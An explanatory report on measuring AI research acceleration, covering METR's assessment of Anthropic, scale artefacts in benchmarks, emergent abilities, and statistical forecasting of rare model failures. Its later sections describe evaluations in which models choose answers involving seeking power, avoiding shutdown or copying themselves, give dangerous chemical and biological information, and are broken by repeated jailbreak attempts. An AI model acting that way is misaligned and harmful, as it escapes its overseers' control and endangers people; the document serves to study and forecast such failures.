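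The next model's result seemed to support the jump. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, and placed it only 1.0 point above the old trend, within the error bars. Nine days is too short to show whether Mythos Preview sped up later research, but the result does suggest that the two models belong on different trend lines. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a page of notes on the forum LessWrong, treats Mythos as a new and larger family of models than Opus. When a company starts a larger family, its best score can jump even if neither family is improving faster than before.

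Anthropic's slope ratio excludes Opus 4.7 because the calculation uses only record-breaking models, and Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview. That rule makes sense for tracking the best available system, but it removes the results that would show a return to the old trend. It also favours models whose scores are too high by chance, since a positive error makes a record more likely. If the errors are equally large throughout, this raises the whole line and has little effect on the slope. On AECI, the errors are largest for the newest models, so the rule can itself add a slight upward bend.

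In April, Anthropic did not think the bend reflected a doubling of progress caused by AI. Its most direct evidence was interviews with the people responsible for the advances, who said they had made them without much help from the models of the time. It could not give details without revealing the research. When the company followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself, the contributions turned out to be smaller than claimed. Anthropic also pointed out that the slope up to a new model measures the help its makers got from older models, so it can't show what the new model will add. It did not know whether the steeper trend would continue.

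### METR's assessment and the unreleased models

The later data come from METR's November 2026 assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees there and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

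Their central measurement is a slope ratio of 1.9 on AECI, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The wider range of 1.3 to 3 is a judgement. It covers only well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline, according to passages thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Including unreleased models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7, the figure in the system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, to about 1.9. The Indian Express lists three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. METR also had scores for an unreleased model from 2022. As thezvi explains, with public models alone one could still argue that capability jumped at Mythos but the pace was otherwise unchanged; the unreleased models made that account hard to maintain.

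If a jump of 5.8 points in April 2026 were the only change, lines fitted to evenly spaced models would give a ratio of roughly 1.4 to 1.6 by October, depending on whether the analyst forces the two lines to meet. That range is around the bottom of METR's interval. The new ratio therefore favours a steeper trend over a single jump, but the scores of the last few models are the best evidence.

dprkay redrew METR's chart to compare the possibilities and reached a mixed answer. A jump alone did not fit, but a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted quite well. On this reading the underlying pace has risen by about 60% rather than 90%, and the rest of the gain came in one step. The difference is large for a forecast, because a steeper slope keeps adding to the lead over the old trend and a step does not.

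Delays in releasing models can also distort a trend. The recent pace on dprkay's version of the chart is about 29 points a year, so a model that waits three months for release enters a public chart about 7 points behind the company's internal level. A constant delay doesn't distort the trend, because it shifts every point by the same amount. But if companies start holding back their strongest models for longer, the public trend flattens while the internal one continues. Older models can also be missing. When METR enlarged its task set, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer available.

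### Why the figure could be too high or too low

When METR varied its method, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny. The low end is close to no acceleration and falls below the statistical interval. As with the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an interval calculated within one method does not include the uncertainty from the choice of method. This is a good reason to prefer METR's looser range of 1.3 to 3.

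When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is an artefact and 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. The competitors' scores would then exaggerate their models' capability, and the all-developer ratio would understate Anthropic's acceleration.

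The blogger nostalgebraist suggests another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, which is that Anthropic's break may simply reflect the arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, later than at OpenAI. On the public ECI, the industry's record scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Almost all of that speedup came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models show no change of pace then, but a similar doubling about a year later. Each company has therefore sped up once, by a factor of about two. If coding agents had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the industry should be moving at four times its original pace, and it isn't.

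This would also help explain the ratio of 1.4. METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so it covers most of OpenAI's faster growth. Including all developers makes the earlier slope steeper and the ratio smaller.

The weak point of this argument is the timing. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before its trend changed, so the argument depends on when its reinforcement learning became large enough to matter, which outsiders can't check. A one-off change in training should produce a steeper but straight line, whereas AI that speeds up its own development should make the line keep bending upwards. A single year of data after the break is too little to tell the two explanations apart.

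A change of leader can steepen an industry-wide trend even if no company speeds up. If each company's scores follow a straight line, the record score rises faster whenever a faster-improving company takes the lead. A total can also accelerate this way, as its faster-growing parts come to make up more of it. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total had risen, which can raise the total's growth rate even if neither company speeds up. If one company grows 3.5-fold every year and another, a tenth of its size, grows tenfold, their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.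 An analyst who suspects this effect can plot each company separately, as nostalgebraist did.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80% of it, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It is confident that the computing power Anthropic uses for training did not start to grow faster, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation but not all of them. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* mentions more hiring as a possible one.

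The staff surveys are harder to use. The Indian Express reports that employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. METR considers the figure unreliable. Even if it were exact, progress would not be 12 times as fast, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In April, when the typical estimate was about 4, Anthropic calculated that the overall pace of progress had less than doubled, and that doubling it would take roughly ten times as much uplift, or a factor of about 40. If the pace of progress grows as a fixed power of productivity and doubles at a factor of 40, a factor of 12 makes progress about 1.6 times as fast, which is within METR's range but below its central figure.

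Readers can't check most of this because of the redactions, which Anthropic told METR were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Xataka, the missing material includes estimates of the acceleration in training, the division of progress between computing power, data and algorithms, forecasts for future models, and the analysis of several bottlenecks. Full access would not have settled everything, since METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine them.

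There are still some reasons to trust the result. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, and it could disclose that there were redactions and which findings depended on them. Its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, so it is unlikely to have searched for a breakpoint that would produce one.

### Anthropic's response and its threshold

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research by an amount that was hard to state exactly. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster and so increase the risks that worried METR.

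METR also published a review of the risk report that Anthropic had released in August, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). The dispute was over a very small difference. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator, using numbers in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. No method in this field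 can distinguish 1.97 from 2, and METR's own interval extends far to both sides.

Anthropic's threshold also requires that the automation of AI research cause the speed-up, which a slope ratio can't test. Anthropic therefore uses the ratio mainly to rule out an AI-caused acceleration when there is no acceleration at all. If there is one, someone still has to find the cause. If METR's 80% refers to the extra pace, AI accounts for 0.72 of the additional 0.9 and would by itself have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. For AI alone to double the pace, the total would have to reach 2.25 times the old rate. That is also within METR's interval, so the data are consistent with AI having doubled the pace or having fallen short. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, read the assessment and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

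On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment appeared, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its stock-market listing to state that it had met the threshold. An earlier version had warned that it might do so imminently. Anthropic based the decision on an extrapolation from its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, while calling that judgement uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the system card is about a single model and the prospectus is about where the company's research is heading.

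The company has since raised the safety and security standards it must meet before it trains its next frontier model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company delayed the start of this training, planned for November, by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said no incident had prompted the delay.

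## Acceleration that depends on the measuring scale

Anthropic's slope ratio of 1.9 describes a change of pace only if a point near the top of AECI represents as much progress as a point lower down. If each recent point represented 10% less progress than an earlier one, the true ratio would be about 1.7, and if it represented 10% more, about 2.1. Anthropic's threshold of 2 lies between those values.

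On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps always represent equal amounts. Finishing positions in a race do not form an interval scale, because the winner may be a second or an hour ahead of the runner-up.

Suppose that an ability x rises at a steady rate c, and that a test reports the score y = g(x), where g always increases. The score then rises at the rate g′(x) · c, and the slope ratio between a later and an earlier period is

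g′(x₂) / g′(x₁)

The rate c cancels out, so any acceleration comes entirely from the scale. If g squares the ability, the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 1, 4, 9 and 16, and the gains grow from 3 to 5 to 7. If g takes the square root, the gains shrink. Both versions rank the AI models in the same order, so we can't tell which version is right by checking which model beats which.

The choice of scale also affects forecasts. If the time horizon rises from one hour to four hours in a year, extending a straight line in hours gives a forecast of seven hours for the following year, while extending a straight line in the logarithm of hours gives 16 hours.

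### All-or-nothing scores

Researchers debated a version of this problem before METR published its first time horizons. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper listed dozens of cases in which performance stayed close to guessing as models grew and then rose well above it. Versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² arithmetic operations did no better than chance, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did much better.

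While scores stay flat, the trend can't be used to predict when they will rise. The largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. PaLM, a later Google model of the same general design, scored above chance after training with about eight times as much computation.

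*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) traced many of these jumps to the scoring. A language model writes its answer one token (a digit or a piece of a word) at a time. If each token is correct with probability p, independently of the others, all L tokens are correct with probability p^L. A score that counts only perfect answers therefore stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply, even if p improves smoothly.

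In a hypothetical five-step task, three successive models get each step right with probability 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. Their chances of completing the whole task are 0.03, 0.33 and 0.77. The table compares the gain from the first model to the second with the gain from the second to the third, on four scales.

| Scale | First model | Second model | Third model | Second gain divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
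| Probability that a step is right | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Log-odds that a step is right | 0 | 1.39 | 2.94 | 1.1 |
| Probability that all five steps are right | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 1.5 |
| Average number of steps per error | 2 | 5 | 20 | 5 |

If the models appeared a year apart, an analyst could report that the rate of progress had halved, stayed nearly the same, risen by half or risen fivefold, depending on which row they used, even though every row covers the same models.

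Small tests make such jumps look sharper. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes the five-step task about once in 400 attempts, so on a test of 100 questions it will most likely score zero and look incapable. Schaeffer and colleagues generated extra arithmetic problems for the GPT-3 family and found that even the smallest model did better than chance. When they rescored the same answers by counting the token additions, deletions and replacements needed to correct them, performance improved smoothly with model size.

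Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from which many of the reported jumps came. Over 92% of the jumps appeared under two scoring rules. One accepts only an exact match with the right answer. The other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model gives the right option the highest probability, so that probability can rise steadily for a long time before the model gets any credit. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which uses the squared error of the model's probabilities, its jumps disappeared. They also deliberately created jumps in image-processing networks that improved smoothly, by counting only reconstructions with an error below a chosen cutoff.

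Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They noted that exact-match scoring can hide gradual gains, and that on six BIG-Bench tasks the models' prediction error fell while their scores stayed flat. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, partly because it doesn't predict the model size at which the score will start rising sharply.

All-or-nothing scoring can still be the right choice. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a cyberattack that fails at its last step has failed. The steep rise then has real consequences, and the smoother scale helps analysts anticipate it. If step accuracy has gone from 0.8 to 0.95 and may soon reach 0.99, an analyst can calculate that success on a 20-step task has gone from 1% to 36% and may soon reach 82%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which they aren't in real tasks, so it is only a rough guide, but it is better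 than extrapolating from a series of near-zero scores.

### Jumps that survive a change of scale

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that some reported cases of language models suddenly acquiring abilities came from the analysis, not that models never acquire abilities suddenly. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence. Later experiments have partly supported their view.

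In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and plotted their test scores against pre-training loss instead of size. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four, two general exams and two sets of mathematics problems, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. On the exams, the probability that models assigned to the right answer showed the same threshold, so a coarse scoring rule can't be the whole explanation. Past that threshold, though, scores climbed gradually, which is better evidence for a bend in the curve than for a leap.

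Chance during training is another possible cause. Before training, a developer fills a model with random numbers, which depend on a starting value called the seed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from hundreds of seeds on tasks such as adding numbers longer than any in the training data. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, models that had learned the method and models that had not. The probability of learning it rose gradually with size once the models had a certain minimum capacity.

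Most charts show only one training run for each size. If the chance of success is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four successive sizes, the average rises in even steps, but a chart of single runs might show two failures followed by two successes. Zhao and colleagues found the same clusters with a continuous measure of error, so these jumps are real for the individual model even though the chance of success doesn't jump at that size. They found similar clusters in a language model with 500 million parameters when they reset its last layers and trained it further with 80 random seeds. A version three times as large learned the task every time.

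*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked inside models for the cause of abrupt gains. It compared ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of small language models with copies saved throughout training. Abilities such as continuing a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, at different times for different seeds, and on average earlier in larger models. Each appearance coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model draws on. Copying the new attention patterns into the last saved model without the ability recovered most of the improvement. This intervention is stronger evidence than a curve alone because it identifies what changed in the model.

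Another approach is to look for breaks in several continuous measures at once. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in measures such as word length and vocabulary, which would be an odd coincidence if each break were an artefact of its own scale. But measures of the same text are closely related, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measures would be.

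The models in these seed and attention experiments were all far smaller than today's leading systems, and no one trains a leading system hundreds of times to measure how much the results vary by chance. Sudden gains in single abilities are also compatible with a smooth overall trend. If a model acquires thousands of small abilities at scattered times, an index that averages them will rise steadily. The index would accelerate only if many of the abilities arrived closer together or the scale gave later ones more weight.

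### From human time to AI difficulty

METR's time horizon seems to avoid the problem, because an hour is the same length everywhere on the scale. But METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026 two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, tested that assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, f:

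log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, and α is the ability of the AI. All the AIs share the slope β and the curve f. The data determine f, which can be any shape that never decreases. If f is a straight line, the formula becomes the single-slope version that predicted best in Barry's tests for METR and that Nguyen and Fithian used as their baseline.

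They also built a fuller version in which each task has its own difficulty, scattered around the curve, and tasks in the same family tend to be hard or easy together. This version also allows for correlation between an AI's repeated attempts at a task. Those attempts all had the same result in 83% of cases, whereas the baseline, which treats attempts as independent, predicted about 60%.

The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so within that range, tasks that take people much longer are hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

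A flat stretch in f can produce a false acceleration. At the 50% horizon h, both sides of the formula are zero, so α = β · f(log₂ h). If ability rises steadily, the horizon doubles faster where f is less steep. Suppose the doubling time is 7 months on the straight parts of the curve, and the curve is a quarter as steep between 2 and 30 minutes (an invented figure). The doubling time in that range is then 1.75 months, so the horizon covers the 3.9 doublings from 2 to 30 minutes in about 7 months instead of 27. Above 30 minutes, the doubling time returns to 7 months. A trend fitted within the flat stretch would show the horizon growing four times as fast, even though the AI systems were improving at the same rate as before.

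To check that the curve wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. They compared the predictions with the baseline's on 12 measures, using four scoring rules with three ways of weighting the tasks. Both of their versions did better on all 12. For most individual AIs the difference was too small to be sure of, and much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates for those models fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new success curves nearly coincide, so the flat stretch has little effect on the latest horizons.

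METR's published horizons don't show the burst that a flat stretch should cause. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities α from their fuller version to fit METR's chart, the two series were almost identical (R² = 0.996). METR's values were closer to these abilities than to the recalculated time horizons, probably because METR's straight line uses a model's results on every task, so one flat stretch hardly affects it. METR's horizons are in effect close to a general ability score labelled in minutes, and the minutes may not be literally accurate for models of the GPT-4 era. The similarity to an ability score is fairly good news for the trend, because that score doesn't speed up merely from crossing the flat stretch.

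Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, but they warn that the relationship between human time and AI difficulty may bend again on tasks longer than 30 hours, where they had no data. A flat stretch there could make progress appear to explode, and a steep stretch could make it appear to level off. They recommend publishing the curve f alongside the horizons, and a chart of how often each new AI succeeds at tasks of fixed lengths, such as 15 minutes or 4 hours.

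Errors in the human completion times can also distort the scale. METR's Thomas Kwa thinks they have little effect on the long-run doubling time, because the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or 13.3 doublings. If errors stretched that whole range by a factor of two, the doubling time would come out only about 7% too short. The same error has a larger effect over a shorter range. Going from 1 hour to 16 hours takes four doublings, and an extra factor of two would make it five, so the trend would appear 25% faster. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham has pointed out that METR could have misjudged the acceleration of 2025 if its time estimates for the longer tasks are consistently too high or too low.

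### The case against any vertical axis

In August 2026 Gregory Lewis, one of the critics of METR's chart whom Nguyen and Fithian cite, argued that no measure of AI ability has equal units. Lewis distinguishes the link between a score and what the test measures from the link between what it measures and what people care about, such as usefulness or danger. Loose links are enough for ranking. Someone who answers six questions on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who answers four, but nobody would call that person 50% better. Claims about how much better something is, or how much faster progress has become, need both links to be very tight.

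Measuring in hours doesn't solve this. If hours were equal units of capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about 5 hours, to Opus 4.6, with about 12, would be larger than all previous AI progress combined. Lewis finds that conclusion absurd. The explanation Lewis offers is that the time a person needs seems to grow exponentially with a task's difficulty, so an AI that improved by equal steps in difficulty would show exponential growth in hours. The data fit this: each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a score about 6 percentage points higher on METR's set of tasks. *how to game the metr plot* had already suggested that the horizon might add little information to a plain accuracy score. However, Lewis's explanation doesn't explain away an acceleration, because analysts look for one on the logarithmic chart, where exponential growth is already a straight line.

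Lewis separately argues that the apparent speed-up of 2024 may reflect a shift in the Epoch Capabilities Index towards skills that the new reasoning models happened to have. Many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning appeared that year, around the same time as those models. The new tests' score curves are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks, so they separate models more sharply. The index also gives every benchmark's score curve the same shape, apart from position and steepness, and Lewis sees no reason why chess puzzles and science questions should share one.

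METR's tasks could have a similar problem. The shortest quarter are mostly very short SWAA tasks, and Lewis finds that progress speeds up near the point where models move beyond them. If the longer tasks also separate models more sharply, two of the measures that show an acceleration in 2024 share a flaw and don't confirm each other. Lewis also thinks this would explain why Epoch AI found no acceleration on its coding test, which is a single benchmark with a shallower curve.

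Epoch AI's fitting procedure pulls the steepness of different benchmarks closer together. Without that pull, the newer benchmarks come out about twice as steep as the older ones. If the true ratio is 2 and the index uses 1.5, gains on the newer benchmarks look about a third too large compared with gains on the older ones. This rough calculation ignores any tilt towards particular skills, but a third is much less than the two- to threefold difference in slope that Epoch AI found between reasoning models and others.

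### Outside units and agreement between measures

The best reply to Lewis is to use quantities that already matter outside the test. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees with Lewis about most benchmarks, because their designers can stretch any part of the scale by including more questions of that difficulty. It has fewer objections to time horizons, the profits that AI agents earn, and measurements of how much faster people work with AI. If the question is about money, a doubling of profits is meaningful without a theory of intelligence.

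Measurements in outside units support conclusions only about what they measure. METR warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work that AI can take over. Even if people have to step in half as often, the remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. Horizons also vary with the kind of work, and METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. OpenAI found that the price of a freelance programming job, a reasonable proxy for the hours it takes, did not correlate with a model's success at it. Lewis accepts that economic measures are the least bad option, but they respond late and depend on many things besides ability.

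Agreement between several measures is the other reply. One distorted scale can bend a trend, but it would be a strange coincidence if unrelated scales all bent in the same month. The difficulty is finding unrelated scales. The Y-axis essay guesses that 20 benchmarks with the same trend may amount to only about three data points. The usual formula for the effective number of independent measurements shows how easily that can happen:

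n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With n = 20 benchmarks and a correlation of ρ = 0.3 between their errors, the effective number of independent benchmarks is 3.0. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind can't raise that number above 3.3. A measure from a different field, or one based on customers' spending, would help more.

Comparing companies is another way to check for a stretched scale. If part of the scale is stretched, every company's trend should steepen when its models reach that score, whatever the date. On the public ECI, as nostalgebraist noted, OpenAI's models sped up in 2024 and Anthropic's about a year later. A stretched scale can't explain both unless Anthropic's scores were a full year behind. A tilt towards reasoning is harder to rule out, because it would inflate each company's scores once that company began training reasoning models on a large scale. Analysts could test for this tilt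 by scoring each model only on benchmarks older than the model. Lewis expects the speed-up would still appear, slightly weaker, but wouldn't take that as proof that the scale is sound.

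## Forecasting rare failures from limited samples

A failure rate has a natural unit, so it avoids most of the argument over scales, but the worst failures may never occur in a test. Anthropic points out that developers run evaluations on thousands of examples, while a deployed model may process billions of queries a day. A failure that occurs once in ten million queries would probably not appear in a test of a million, but it would occur about 100 times in every billion queries.

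### What a clean test rules out

Suppose that a developer runs 1,000 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)^1000. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that probability drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.3%

A clean test of this size is therefore compatible with 3,000 failures in a million uses. For n clean trials, the limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues study the difference between a system that works 99.9% of the time and one that works 99.999% of the time. By the 3/n rule, a developer needs 3,000 clean trials to support the first claim and 300,000 to support the second.

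The upper limit on the failure rate can also create a false trend. If a company tests one model on 1,000 prompts and its successor on 10,000, and neither fails, the limit falls from 0.3% to 0.03% even if the successor is no safer.

The rule assumes independent trials, but test prompts are often variations on each other. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used 7,725 queries, made up of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries. If a model passed one trial of all 7,725, the limit would seem to be 0.04%. But if paraphrases of the same query always succeed or fail together, there are only 309 independent trials, and the limit is 1%.

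### Extending the upper tail

A single response is either a failure or not, but the probability that a prompt produces a failure is a continuous quantity. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use it to forecast failures that have not yet occurred. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw test prompts at random from the same source as the prompts expected in deployment. For each one, estimate the probability p that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour, either by sampling many responses or by reading the probability of a particular answer directly from the model.
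2. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Rank the prompts. The highest score among 1,000 prompts stands for a rarity of about one in 1,000, the second highest for two in 1,000, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line through the ten highest scores, with the logarithm of rarity on the other axis.
5. Extend the line to the rarity that matters, such as one in 100,000, and convert the score back into a probability.

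The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For a wide class of distributions, the share of cases above a high score falls exponentially as the score rises, so the logarithm of that share falls linearly. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this for their scores, but it is still an assumption.

In terms of the original probabilities, the line means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The table shows an invented case where this factor is two thirds, with measurements in the first two rows and forecasts in the rest.

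| Rarity of the prompt | −log₁₀ p | Probability of failure on that prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| One in 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| One in 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| One in 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| One in 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |

A developer who sampled one response from each of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly see no failures here. But by looking at each prompt's probability of failure, the developer could see that some prompts are much more likely to fail than others, and estimate how fast the highest probability grows with the number of queries.

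Jones and colleagues use the same line to forecast the failure probability of the worst prompt, the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each prompt once. That last chance can be high even when every prompt looks safe. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

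The researchers tested the method on two kinds of behaviour. In one, Claude models gave information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In the other, a model with one of about 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions) answered multiple-choice questions, and the unwanted answers involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 test prompts and mostly extended to between 10,000 and 90,000 prompts, or to 500,000 for the chance of at least one failure. The table compares the errors with those of a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. A typical error here is ten to the power of the average error in log₁₀.

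| Forecast | Typical error, line through the top ten | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst prompt, dangerous substances | 50-fold | 230-fold |
| Share of prompts above a threshold, dangerous substances | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| At least one failure, dangerous substances | 20-fold | 330-fold |
| Worst system prompt, unwanted choices | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Share of system prompts above 50%, unwanted choices | 11-fold | 12,500-fold |

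The bell curve does badly because its shape depends mostly on ordinary prompts. An average error of 50-fold is still large, and individual errors vary widely. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their worst-prompt forecasts for dangerous substances were within a factor of ten. If the average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than a thousandfold on average. Larger test sets improved the forecasts. When extrapolating from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

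Most errors were on the cautious side. The line underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

### When the line misleads

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains where the errors come from. Part of the tendency to overestimate comes from step 3, which places the highest of 1,000 scores at a rarity of one in 1,001. The true rarity of that score is random and averages about one in 1,780 on a logarithmic scale. The tenth-highest score is much closer to its assumed place, so the fitted line climbs too fast and the forecast is usually too high. A curved tail can add an error in either direction.

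A rare kind of prompt that the test set doesn't contain is more dangerous. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is written in a style that makes the model much more likely to fail. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of including none of them, while a million uses will include about 100. The fitted line then describes only the ordinary prompts, and no fitting method can recover the missing information.

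Schwarzer and Niekum found such underestimates with real users' prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one of the worse cases, a forecast from 250 prompts to another 2,050, only about eight times as many, was too low by a factor of about 60.

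One unusual proposal is to change the model itself, training it so that its failures become easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and 60 and lowered the worst-case risk.

The shape of the tail is also hard to check from a small sample. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, estimated the tail index of toxicity scores for a small model's responses. The index describes how slowly scores become rarer as they get more extreme. With 2,000 prompts, adding random noise to the model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The fit to the smaller sample had passed a standard goodness-of-fit test.

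Zhou calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in the index takes about 1,570 extreme scores from each model, while Jones and colleagues fit their line to ten. They can use so few because they assume a particular tail shape instead of estimating it. This makes the forecast less noisy, but with ten points they would have little chance of noticing if the assumption were wrong.

### Why repeated attempts produce a power law

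The method above concerns many different prompts, but people can also try the same prompt many times, so the number of attempts matters too. Earlier studies of repeated attempts, both at solving mathematical problems and at getting past models' safeguards, found that the average success rate approached 100% as the number of attempts, k, grew. The remaining gap shrank roughly as a power law, k^(−b), where b is a constant.

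That is odd, because each prompt on its own should follow an exponential. If a prompt produces a failure with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of no failure in k attempts is (1 − p)^k, or about e^(−pk) when p is small. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that every individual curve was exponential for 128 mathematical problems and 159 harmful requests, although the average usually wasn't.

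The explanation lies in how p varies between prompts. If f(p) is the distribution of p, the share of prompts with no failure after k attempts is

S(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp, from 0 to 1

A convenient choice for f is the beta distribution, which is proportional to p^(a−1) · (1 − p)^(b−1). Its parameter a controls how many prompts have a tiny p (a smaller a means more of them), and b now controls the other end. The extra factor (1 − p)^k only raises the exponent on (1 − p) from b − 1 to b + k − 1, so the integral is another beta function:

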